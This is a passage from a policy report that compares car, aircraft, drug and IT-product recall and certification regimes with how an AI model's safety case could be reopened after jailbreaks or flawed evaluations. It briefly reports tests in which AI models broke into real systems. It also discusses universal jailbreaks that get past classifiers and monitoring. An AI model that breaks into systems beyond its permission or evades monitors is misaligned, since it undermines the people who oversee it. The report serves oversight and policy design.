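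Outsiders can rarely fill in the last item in the table because they have not seen the safety case. The developer must fill it in when the report arrives, and should record its reasons if it decides that no claim is affected. An incomplete report is still worth sending. The EU Code allows developers to submit an incident report with information missing as long as they say so, and a developer could accept jailbreak reports from researchers on the same terms.

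## How are products already in use recalled?

The European Commission can request the recall of an AI model, but the AI Act sets out no detailed recall procedure. Cars and medical products have had such procedures for decades, and recall law determines much of what a carmaker or drug company must do when it receives a report of a dangerous fault. In both sectors, companies often repair recalled products where they are.

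### What US law requires of carmakers

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no regulator approves a safety case before a new model goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for problems afterwards. Under the legal definitions in *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*, a defect can lie in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials, and it is a safety defect if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. NHTSA (2016) considers vulnerabilities in automated safety technology to be safety defects too if the risk is unreasonable, which is the closest recall law comes to covering a jailbreak.

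Manufacturers start many recalls on their own and others under pressure from an NHTSA investigation. If a company refuses, NHTSA can seek a court order. Carmakers must also regularly send the agency data on injury claims, complaints and reports from the field, which NHTSA uses to spot trends before anyone has established a defect. AI developers have no comparable duty in the United States.

The federal regulation *49 C.F.R. Part 573* gives a manufacturer five working days to report a safety defect. The period starts when the manufacturer or NHTSA determines that the defect exists, which may be long after the first accident. The law firm Honigman warns in *Part I Navigating NHTSA* that a manufacturer cannot gain time by declining to make the determination once the available information suggests a defect.

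After the recall begins, the manufacturer sends NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. If the agency doubts that the repair works, it can open a new investigation called a recall query.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents in which Teslas using the steering feature had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. The investigation grew to cover 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes about half of them, often because the data were insufficient or the other driver was at fault. It classifies 211 of the remaining 467 as frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften. The investigation identified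 at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

Tesla held that the driver is always responsible for the car, but the defect it eventually reported was that its controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing the feature. Recall law can therefore make a company fix weak safeguards even when every accident also involves a careless user. Under the same standard, an AI developer could not easily defend weak safeguards by pointing to a jailbreaker's bad intentions.

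Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. It decided on the recall on 5 December 2023 and reported it on 12 December, five working days later. By then, the investigation had lasted almost 28 months.

Tesla's Autopilot recall covered 2,031,220 cars, which the company repaired with a remote software update. The update made warnings more prominent, checked drivers' attention more strictly and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. According to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 89.7% of the cars had been repaired by the first quarter of 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025. A second remote recall, for software that could fail to detect an unlatched hood, had reached 99.3% of 1.85 million cars by mid-2026, according to Tesla's *Recall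 Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026). Results were worse when owners had to visit a garage, and federal auditors found in GAO's *Auto Safety* (2011) that many recalled vehicles were never repaired.

These percentages count installations, so a car with an ineffective update would count as repaired. On 25 April 2024, when about nine in ten cars had the update, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query into the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, including all three types of crash that the agency had identified before the recall.

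The agency's own tests added to the doubt, because testers who covered the cabin camera could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The remedy also included a simpler way of switching Autopilot on, meant to prevent confusion about which functions were active. It was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on or off even while driving, so those who most needed it could easily leave it off.

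Twenty crashes do not establish that the update failed, because the crash rate may still have fallen. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week on Autopilot, with and without the update, which would allow crash rates to be compared. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted what share of crashes each change would prevent. A prediction made before the fix would give a later reviewer something definite to check. NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome.

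NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left two related updates out of the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads. A company that can send software to every car at any time can repair a safety defect without calling it a defect. That may be acceptable for small problems. In April 2026 the agency closed an investigation of Tesla's remote driving feature without a recall, because incidents were rare and minor and Tesla had sent out a series of updates (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026)). Electrek reported that NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. Unlike an ordinary update, a formal recall comes with a public description of the fault, a count of repairs and a remedy that the regulator can reopen.

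### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo owns all its robotaxis and can change their software or restrict where they drive without asking a customer. This makes it similar to a company that runs an AI model on its own servers. Waymo decided on three recalls in just over six months.

| Fault | First known event | First response | Decision to recall | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving off again beside a stopped school bus | 22 September 2025 | A software fix, with service continuing | 2 December 2025 | 5–17 November 2025 |
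| Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 20 April 2026 | Limits, the same day, on where and when the cars drive | 24 April 2026 | Still in development in early May |
| Driving into freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Limits on freeway driving | 8 June 2026 | 16–29 June 2026 |

An update triggered the first fault. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. The software then treated some cars as being in a school bus's way, and those cars drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to the interaction between the feature and the update, and it lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Updating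 a model or classifier could similarly undermine a safety claim about another part of an AI system.

Waymo decided on a recall after it had already updated the software in every car. On 24 November, a week after the update was complete, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had a fix and planned to file a recall for it. Before choosing to recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, a comparison of marginal risk. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fix sufficient and refused Texas officials' request to suspend service around schools.

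The fix may not have been enough. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is examining incidents with Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after Waymo updated the cars. On 9 November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is modest evidence, since schools close in summer and a violation can go without a citation, as the first known event did in September 2025.

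In 2026 Waymo was quicker to restrict its service. After an empty car drove into an impassable flooded road, the company changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep cars off roads at risk of flooding. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) treats these limits as an interim remedy. They let the rest of the service continue while engineers worked on the software.

An interim remedy can also fail. In April, after six cars in Phoenix had passed closure signs and entered construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put improvements in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a second restriction, until the company had found and addressed the root causes. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June. The first restriction seems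 to have ended when Waymo had fixed the fault only in the form seen in Phoenix. A developer that blocks the exact wording of a jailbreak and then restores full access similarly risks the fault returning in another form.

### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, found it easier to fix a software fault than to repair its relations with regulators. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

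California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information by not showing officials the dragging. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

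At that rate the fault was rare, and the patch took weeks. But Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. By then NHTSA had fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. A patch can keep the car from doing the same thing again, but it doesn't restore a regulator's trust in the company's reports, which the regulator needs to judge every other claim about the car.

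### Medical devices and medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or clears many products before sale and also oversees recalls. Companies usually start a recall themselves, and the FDA then assigns it one of three classes based on how likely and how severe the harm is. The last column applies the classes to Model M.

| Class | Risk from using the product | A finding about M that might fit |
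|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of death or serious harm | A universal jailbreak that also gets past the monitoring |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | A narrow jailbreak that unlocks one minor kind of attack |
| III | Harm is unlikely | A jailbreak that produces only textbook material |

The recall classes measure absolute risk, so a contaminated medicine stays in the same class even if a competitor's tablets are equally contaminated. Like Anthropic's jailbreak scale, the classes do not cover the discovery that M's hacking tests ended too early.

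The FDA's reporting rule for medical devices avoids some of the argument over what counts as a defect. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report this within ten working days of starting, even if it maintains that it has found no defect. A correction can be a repair, a new label or a software change made where the device is in use. If a correction is too minor to report, the manufacturer must keep a record of why it didn't report it.

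AI developers change their safeguards so often that a report on every change would be useless. A reporting rule could cover only changes that repair a claim in the safety case. If M's developer rebuilt its classifiers because claim B had failed, the authority would learn of it within two weeks, even if nobody had been hurt and no incident rule applied.

The FDA can order a device recall if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. For most medicines it can only request one, though it can also begin proceedings to withdraw approval. The recalling company reports how many customers it has notified, how many have replied and how many units it has corrected or recovered. It also carries out effectiveness checks, which for the most serious recalls may mean contacting every customer. These checks establish that people received the notice and acted on it but, like Tesla's percentages,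 do not test the repair.

A repair can also do harm. In 2017 the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, because a nearby attacker with the right equipment could have changed a patient's heart rhythm or drained the battery. No such attack was known. Based on earlier updates, the manufacturer, Abbott, estimated a 0.003% chance that the update would make a pacemaker stop working completely, or about 14 failures if every patient had it. The FDA advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors and recommended against replacing the devices.

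### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale for more than four years after a large trial linked it to heart attacks. The FDA approved it in 1999. Its manufacturer, Merck, then ran the VIGOR trial to test whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. Among patients with rheumatoid arthritis, Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems. But 20 of the 4,047 patients who took it had heart attacks, compared with four of the 4,029 who took naproxen. When the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in November 2000, the article included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. The journal's editors criticised the omission five years later.

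Heart attacks were five times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen in VIGOR. Vioxx might cause heart attacks, or naproxen might prevent them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which was an undercutting defeater because, if it was right, VIGOR was no evidence against Vioxx. It was plausible because naproxen affects blood clotting somewhat as aspirin does. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

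A trial against a placebo could separate the explanations, since a placebo does not protect the heart. Merck never completed one designed mainly to measure heart risk. In April 2002 the FDA added information about the risk to the label, and doctors continued to prescribe the drug. APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps, provided the answer. Of its 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004.

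Later that year, Jüni and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the available trials in *The Lancet* and concluded that the danger had been evident by the end of 2000. They also found that naproxen's protective effect was small. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The range depends on which trial's risk estimate is used, but even the lower figure would have justified an early trial to test the naproxen theory.

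An explanation that treats a warning sign as harmless therefore needs to be tested by a set date. Anthropic dropped such an explanation for its models' break-ins after about two months, once it had tested the explanation with replays. Merck kept its explanation for years without a similar test.

### Changing a hosted model for everyone at once

A company that runs its model on its own servers can repair every copy in minutes, whereas Tesla needed more than three months to reach nine in ten cars, and Waymo took 12 days to update its fleet in stages. Users benefit when fixes are easy to release, because the developer has little reason to delay them. But the developer may also be tempted to release a patch before testing it properly, and a faulty patch would reach everyone just as quickly. A staged release like Waymo's is a sensible precaution for a new classifier too, if the danger allows a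 few days for it.

Suspension is just as fast. Most recalled cars stay on the road until their owners get the repair, and Tesla drivers could keep using Autopilot while they waited for theirs. Fable 5's users lost the model in one evening. Businesses that had built it into their products had no time to prepare, though they might have had some if the recall had been of a factory machine. A developer can also restrict some uses instead of suspending the whole product, as Waymo did with flooded roads and freeways. M's developer could, for example, switch off long autonomous tasks but still let the model answer ordinary questions. It could also return users to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

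### Defects that people exploit on purpose

Publishing a working jailbreak gives it to more attackers, whereas publishing the fault in Waymo's software does not make flooded roads more common. If an announcement spread M's universal jailbreak from a tenth of attackers to half of them, about 250 dangerous requests would succeed during the five-day repair instead of 55, with monitoring still catching 90%.

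Car recalls have to be public partly because owners must act to get their cars repaired. The developer of a hosted model can repair it without any action from users, so it can tell the regulator at once and wait until after the repair to publish the method for exploiting the flaw. The public can still learn immediately that a serious flaw exists and which uses are restricted.

Carmakers have also dealt with deliberate attacks. In 2015, researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it. They had been sharing their work with the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, for months, and the company had quietly released a patch that owners had to install themselves. Three days after the journalist's article appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, though it knew of no injuries. Publicity prompted a stronger response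 from the company, which is an argument against keeping a flaw secret indefinitely.

An ordinary defect, such as a Waymo's confusion around school buses, also tends to stay fixed because nobody is trying to defeat the repair. When a jailbreak stops working, attackers will immediately look for variants. The number of updated systems is therefore even weaker evidence that a fix works for a model than for a car, and a recall query into the fix would need people to attack the model again.

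### People who never used the product

The people Vioxx harmed also stood to benefit from it, and with a good enough warning they could have weighed the risk against the benefit. The pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged had made no such choice, and neither had the child in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), an investigation the agency opened in January. US vehicle law covers people like them because it defines safety as protecting the public as well as the driver.

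Recall procedures rely on owners wanting the repair. With a dangerous AI model, the user may be an attacker who wants to keep the flaw. This makes little difference for a hosted model, because the developer installs the fix for everyone. For an open-weight model, every fix is optional, as part of Tesla's recall fix was, and the attackers it is meant to stop are the users most likely to decline it.

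The notice would also have to go to different people. A warning to M's customers does little to protect a bank that has never used M but whose software M can now help someone attack. The developer may not know who the likely victims are, so a government agency or an industry's own security group would probably have to pass the warning on. The warning would need to describe what attackers can now do in enough detail for the bank to prepare, but it could leave out the jailbreak.

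## How are safety certificates suspended, revoked and restored?

A recall repairs or removes products that people already have. Reopening an approval means asking whether the reasons for granting it still hold. Either can happen without the other. If a factory contaminates one batch of a medicine, the company recalls the batch, but the medicine stays approved because the evidence that it works is unaffected. If researchers find a flaw in a certified smart card, the card may lose its certificate while millions of copies stay in people's wallets.

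Airliners, medicines and some IT products need approval from an outside authority, and these authorities have rules for withdrawing it. American car recalls involve no such approval, so there is none to reopen.

### Airworthiness directives

Before an airliner can enter service in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. If a problem appears later, the FAA usually leaves the certificate in force and issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding rule on what operators must do to keep flying. Under eCFR's *Part 39*, it issues a directive when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. The second requirement excludes faults limited to one aircraft, such as a badly fitted part. A fault in a hosted AI model would nearly always meet this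 requirement, because every user gets the same model.

According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, a Corrective Action Review Board first decides whether an unsafe condition exists. The agency then typically publishes a proposed rule before the final one, though it can skip the proposal in an emergency.

Evidence that only undercuts the case for a design may not meet the legal test. If an engineer discovers that a wing's stress test used the wrong figures, the wing may still be strong enough, and nobody has yet found an unsafe condition. But the FAA can reinspect and re-examine an aircraft at any time, as GPO notes, so it does not have to find a danger first. As in the cost calculation for AI models, the threshold for a review is lower than that for a compulsory change.

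### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, automatically pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. FAA guidance allowed four seconds for pilots to recognise and counteract the fault. Boeing assumed that they would do so, although it had not told them that MCAS existed.

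On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) found an unsafe condition and gave operators three days to add instructions to the flight manual. It described the change as an interim action and estimated the cost at $85 per aircraft.

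The FAA had already decided that the permanent remedy had to be a change to MCAS. Until that change was made, safety depended on pilots reacting correctly, an assumption the crash had just put in doubt. The new instructions may have helped by warning crews, but nobody had shown that a warning was enough.

Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption six years before the crash. The fullest public account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. One slow reaction does not establish how often airline pilots would fail, but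 it was a good reason to find out, because the safety argument depended on nearly all of them succeeding.

### The estimate of 15 crashes

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that leaving MCAS unchanged would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths across a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, even with the emergency directive in force. The committee puts the life of the fleet at 30 years, which makes one crash every two years. An ABC News report carried by Good Morning America gives the same number of crashes but puts the life of the fleet at about 45 years, which makes one crash every three years.

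The estimate implied only a roughly 2.4% chance of another crash before Boeing changed the software, which the FAA expected to happen by July 2019. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet had almost 400 aircraft in early 2019, so seven months of flying would add up to about 233 aircraft-years. The FAA may have considered this risk tolerable for a short period.

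But the analysts had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If the true figure was one in ten, the chance of a crash before July rises to about 22%. The most important number was therefore a guess about how pilots would react, which was the assumption in doubt. A later National Academies review criticised the FAA's method for turning subjective judgements into very precise probabilities (The Columbian). The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process (HSToday) but lacked quantifiable data on human factors (AVweb). The agency could have measured the failure rate by giving ordinary airline crews the same fault in a simulator without warning.

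### Why nobody reopened the approval

Two reviews between the crashes covered how Boeing had obtained approval for MCAS. On 17 December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analysis after redesigning MCAS during flight tests. It had also treated repeated activation as no worse than a single activation. Boeing concluded that it had broken no rules. An FAA office reached the same conclusion in a draft report on 8 February 2019 but never completed the report.

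Both reviews were about whether Boeing had complied with the certification rules, and neither led anyone to withdraw the claim that pilots would cope. A review of M's safety case could fail in the same way, for example by confirming that the red team had followed the agreed test plan even though the new jailbreak showed that the plan was too easy.

FAA officials also largely blamed the Lion Air pilots, which made the crash look less alarming. In February 2019 they described the accident to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Pilot error might have contributed, but a safety argument that depends on pilots has to allow for the mistakes real pilots make.

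On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. It was the model's second crash. By 12 March, China, Britain, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft, but that evening the FAA said it still had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the aircraft the next day, after seeing satellite data, evidence from the wreckage and a comparison of the two flights. The other authorities had acted without proof that the two crashes had the same cause. The FAA in effect required evidence that the aircraft was dangerous, although the first crash had already given it good reason to doubt the evidence that the aircraft was safe.

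It is harder to say when the assumption was defeated. The 2012 test undercut it, but apparently only Boeing knew. By November 2018 the FAA knew that a sensor fault had set off MCAS and that a crew had lost control. That was enough to justify reopening the approval, even if it didn't prove that most crews would fail. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. This is a serious criticism of the original approval, but it doesn't explain the FAA's delay over the next four months.

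### The return of the 737 MAX

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX with an emergency order that prohibited flights, without revoking the type certificate. It lifted the order on 18 November 2020, the date of the review summary by the FAA (2020), after 20 months. The final directive, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, replaced the one from 2018 and required:

- new flight control software
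- new and revised procedures for the crew
- new display software
- rerouted wiring for the horizontal stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS moved
- a test of the sensor system
- a flight to check that each aircraft was ready for service.

During the grounding, engineers found a wiring fault unrelated to MCAS. Some bundles of wire ran too close together in about 12 places, which could in rare cases have caused a pilot to lose control. They also found a separate software fault that could have moved the stabiliser. If the FAA had lifted the grounding order as soon as Boeing changed MCAS, aircraft might have returned to service with both faults.

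The FAA also had to approve each US airline's training programme, and its inspectors reviewed each stored aircraft. Other countries decided for themselves when to let the aircraft fly again.

### Makena

The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug when early results make a benefit reasonably likely, but requires the company to run a further trial to confirm it. The early evidence for Makena came mainly from a trial of 463 women (RAPS). In 2019, the confirmatory trial, PROLONG, failed to verify a benefit.

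PROLONG removed the reason to expect a benefit from Makena, although it did not prove that the drug could never help anyone, and that was enough for the FDA to require its withdrawal. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, called a favourable assessment of benefits and risks "the touchstone of FDA drug approval", in a statement quoted in Healio's *FDA requires withdrawal of preterm birth prevention drug approval* (2023). The agency did not have to show that Makena was seriously harming patients, because a drug with no established benefit does not justify even modest risks.

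In 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the only approved drug for preventing premature birth, and Covis, which held the approval, requested a hearing. According to JD Supra, Covis offered to restrict the label to women at high risk and to run a new randomised trial in that group, and the dispute produced more than 250 documents. The FDA held the hearing in October 2022, and its outside advisers voted 14–1 for withdrawal, according to NPR's *FDA pulls the only approved drug for preventing premature birth* (2023).

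Covis had a reasonable scientific point, since a drug can fail in a broad trial and still help some patients. One of the advisers, the obstetrician Anjali Kaimal, agreed there should be another trial but thought patients should not receive the drug in the meantime. The FDA adopted this view and ended the drug's approval on 6 April 2023, along with the approvals of eight generic versions that had relied on it (FDA, 2023).

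Makena stayed on sale for more than three years after the failed trial. The hearing gave Covis a fair chance to defend the drug, but the approval remained in force throughout, so Covis gained from every month of delay. An AI developer in the same position could keep selling a model while it argued about a flawed evaluation, and would probably have replaced the model before the hearing.

As with the generics, if M's developer justifies several smaller models by comparing them with M, as the EU Code allows for some updates, a failure of M's safety case should also reopen the smaller models' safety cases.

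### How the EU handles flaws in certified IT products

The EU's cybersecurity certification scheme, EUCC, comes closer to the problem of jailbreaks because it deals with flaws that people exploit on purpose. The scheme, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), covers products such as passport chips, payment terminals and digital signature devices. Companies cannot certify their own products. An independent laboratory tests the product, and a certification body then issues a certificate for up to five years.

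The certificate states how thoroughly the laboratory tested the product's resistance to attack, on a scale from 1 to 5. At levels 1 and 2 the assurance is "substantial", and from 3 upwards it is "high". When someone reports a new vulnerability, the process has five steps:

1. The company that holds the certificate records the report. It must publish a way for outsiders to send reports and must also look for vulnerabilities itself.
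2. It analyses the impact by comparing the vulnerability with what the certificate promises about that exact product. Where applicable, it calculates how capable an attacker would have to be. The time allowed depends on how serious and how easily exploitable the flaw is.
3. If the product probably no longer conforms to its certificate, the company sends a report to the certification body or the national authority without undue delay. The report covers the impact, how close a real attack may be, and whether a fix is possible.
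4. The next move depends on that analysis. If the flaw is "residual", which roughly means that attackers of the relevant strength cannot exploit it in the product's normal setting, the company keeps watching it. If the flaw is more serious and the company can fix it, it proposes a remedy. If no fix is possible, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.
5. The certification body reviews the remedy, with new laboratory tests if necessary. It can confirm the certificate, withdraw it, or replace it with a new one, which may cover less than the old one.

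Suppose M had a certificate of this kind for claim B, that its classifiers stop nearly all dangerous requests. A jailbreak that takes an elite team months to find, and that only the team can use, might count as residual. A universal jailbreak that anyone can paste into M would not, so the developer would have to fix it or lose the certificate.

The certificate would need to state a level of jailbreak resistance, because a guarantee that nobody can jailbreak M would fail at step 4 after the first successful jailbreak.

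### Suspension and patches under EUCC

The certification body can suspend a certificate while the company works on a remedy. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, and only the national authority can extend it, to at most a year in total. The certification body must tell the company why it suspended the certificate, what actions it requires and how long the suspension will last. The company must then inform its customers and the public, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and stop advertising the product as certified.

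A product keeps working after its certificate is suspended. A payment terminal, for example, still takes payments, though a bank may stop buying terminals of that type. Suspension puts pressure on a company whose customers insist on certified products, but it would not stop anyone from misusing M. For an AI model, the authority would also need the power to restrict access to it.

Patches conflict with certification because certified products must be identical to the one the laboratory tested. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which requires a new evaluation. If customers had to wait for that evaluation, they would keep using a product with a known vulnerability.

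EUCC deals with this by letting a company have its patching procedure assessed in advance. If a confirmed vulnerability has critical effects, the company can release a patch at once. It must submit the patch to the laboratory within five working days, and customers already have the fix during the new evaluation. M's developer could similarly have its method for retraining and testing classifiers approved before release. It could then block a universal jailbreak the same day, and independent testers would attack the new classifier afterwards.

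The 2025 amendment also recognises that several minor changes can add up to a major one. This is relevant to AI developers that adjust their classifiers every few weeks, because after a year, little may remain of the system the original red team tested.

An unchanged product may also need reassessment because attackers have improved. The same laboratory normally does this and reuses earlier results that still apply. For AI models, AISI's stronger attack method could have prompted such a reassessment.

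EUCC also covers failures by testers. If a laboratory or certification body has broken the rules, the national authority identifies the certificates that may be affected and can have another laboratory repeat the work. AI developers would benefit from a similar procedure, since one outside partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. But an honest mistake in a test might not count as a breach of the rules.

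EUCC has applied only since 27 February 2025, so there is little experience of how it works when a company and a certification body disagree. A company that neglects its duties under the scheme has at most 30 days to put things right, but the impact analysis has no fixed deadline.

### Certificates under the AI Act

*Article 44* of the EU's AI Act covers the certificates that notified bodies, which are independent assessment organisations, issue for some high-risk systems. A certificate lasts up to five years for AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws, and up to four for systems in areas of use listed in the Act. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider fixes the problem by the body's deadline. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the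 provider can appeal.

The power to restrict a certificate is useful because it lets the notified body end the risky uses without affecting the rest. But Article 44 applies only once the body has found that the system does not meet the requirements. Unlike EUCC, it does not itself oblige the provider to analyse each new doubt. It also does not specify whether a suspension stays in force during an appeal.

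A separate article of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the national authority to restrict, suspend or withdraw an assessor's designation as a notified body if the assessor no longer qualifies or fails in its duties.

None of this applies directly to a general-purpose model such as M, which needs no certificate under the Act. The Commission can still restrict such a model using its own enforcement powers.

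### What could carry over to AI

A certificate for M would need a named holder, and the developer is the obvious choice because it controls the weights and the classifiers. Any companies that sell access to M or build it into their own products would need to be told about its flaws, as EUCC already requires when one certified product contains another. Deciding who would issue the certificate is harder, since a company is unlikely to suspend its own approval against its commercial interest.

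The duty to analyse could be introduced first, because it doesn't depend on a certificate. A law could require developers to record every credible jailbreak or evaluation flaw, compare it with the claims in the safety case and keep the reasons for their conclusion. This would be a much smaller burden than a suspension, and a later reviewer could see what the developer knew and when. In Boeing's case, investigators had to reconstruct this from internal emails after two crashes.

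Time limits would have to be much shorter than EUCC's. In the earlier example, a universal jailbreak lets about 11 dangerous requests a day through M's defences. If the developer took 30 days to propose a remedy, about 330 would get through. A limit of a day or two for a first analysis would be more sensible, though developers could have longer for evaluation flaws that nobody is exploiting.

Interim measures need an end date too. In late November 2018 a Boeing official expected the MCAS fix to take about six weeks, and the FAA later planned for July. The emergency directive had no expiry date, so nobody had to decide again whether it was still good enough. If it had lapsed after 42 days, like a suspension under EUCC, the FAA would have had to decide on 19 December, eight days after its review board saw the estimate of 15 crashes. The FAA might still have let the aircraft fly, but it would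 have had to justify doing so.

A right of appeal protects developers from unexplained, open-ended orders like the one that took Fable 5 offline. But if an appeal automatically kept the approval in force, developers could use it to delay withdrawal, as Covis did. One solution is to let a short suspension take effect immediately and require a hearing for anything longer. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, well within the EUCC's 42-day limit on suspensions.

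Suspension could also proceed in stages. The authority could first restrict only the uses of M that a jailbreak affects. It would suspend the whole model if the restriction failed or the developer missed its deadline, and withdraw approval if no adequate fix was possible. The first stage must not depend on the claim that has failed. For instance, closer monitoring would be a poor interim measure against a jailbreak that also evades the monitors. Similarly, new instructions for pilots were a poor interim measure when there was doubt that pilots could react in time.

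## How can a safety case be kept current between reviews?

An approved safety case can become wrong months before anyone formally reopens it. EUCC certificates last up to five years and Anthropic's Risk Reports can be six months apart, but a model's users, tools and attackers change every week. Since 2015, safety engineers have worked on linking the claims in a safety case to live data, so that the people responsible find out sooner when a claim is in doubt.

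### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined the aircraft's recent safety case, which BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn up with a Ministry of Defence team.

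In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the Nimrod safety case. None of the personnel or engineers at the aircraft's home base took part, and very few knew that the safety case existed. It left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. A summary of the review, Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

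Those 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed, because a rare fault can stay hidden for that long. Nimrods had also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to treat the leaks as normal. If the safety case had claimed that fuel could not reach the hot pipes, and had included a count of leaks with that claim, each new leak would have been evidence against it. A company could easily make the same mistake by treating six months without known harm from its model as strong evidence of safety.

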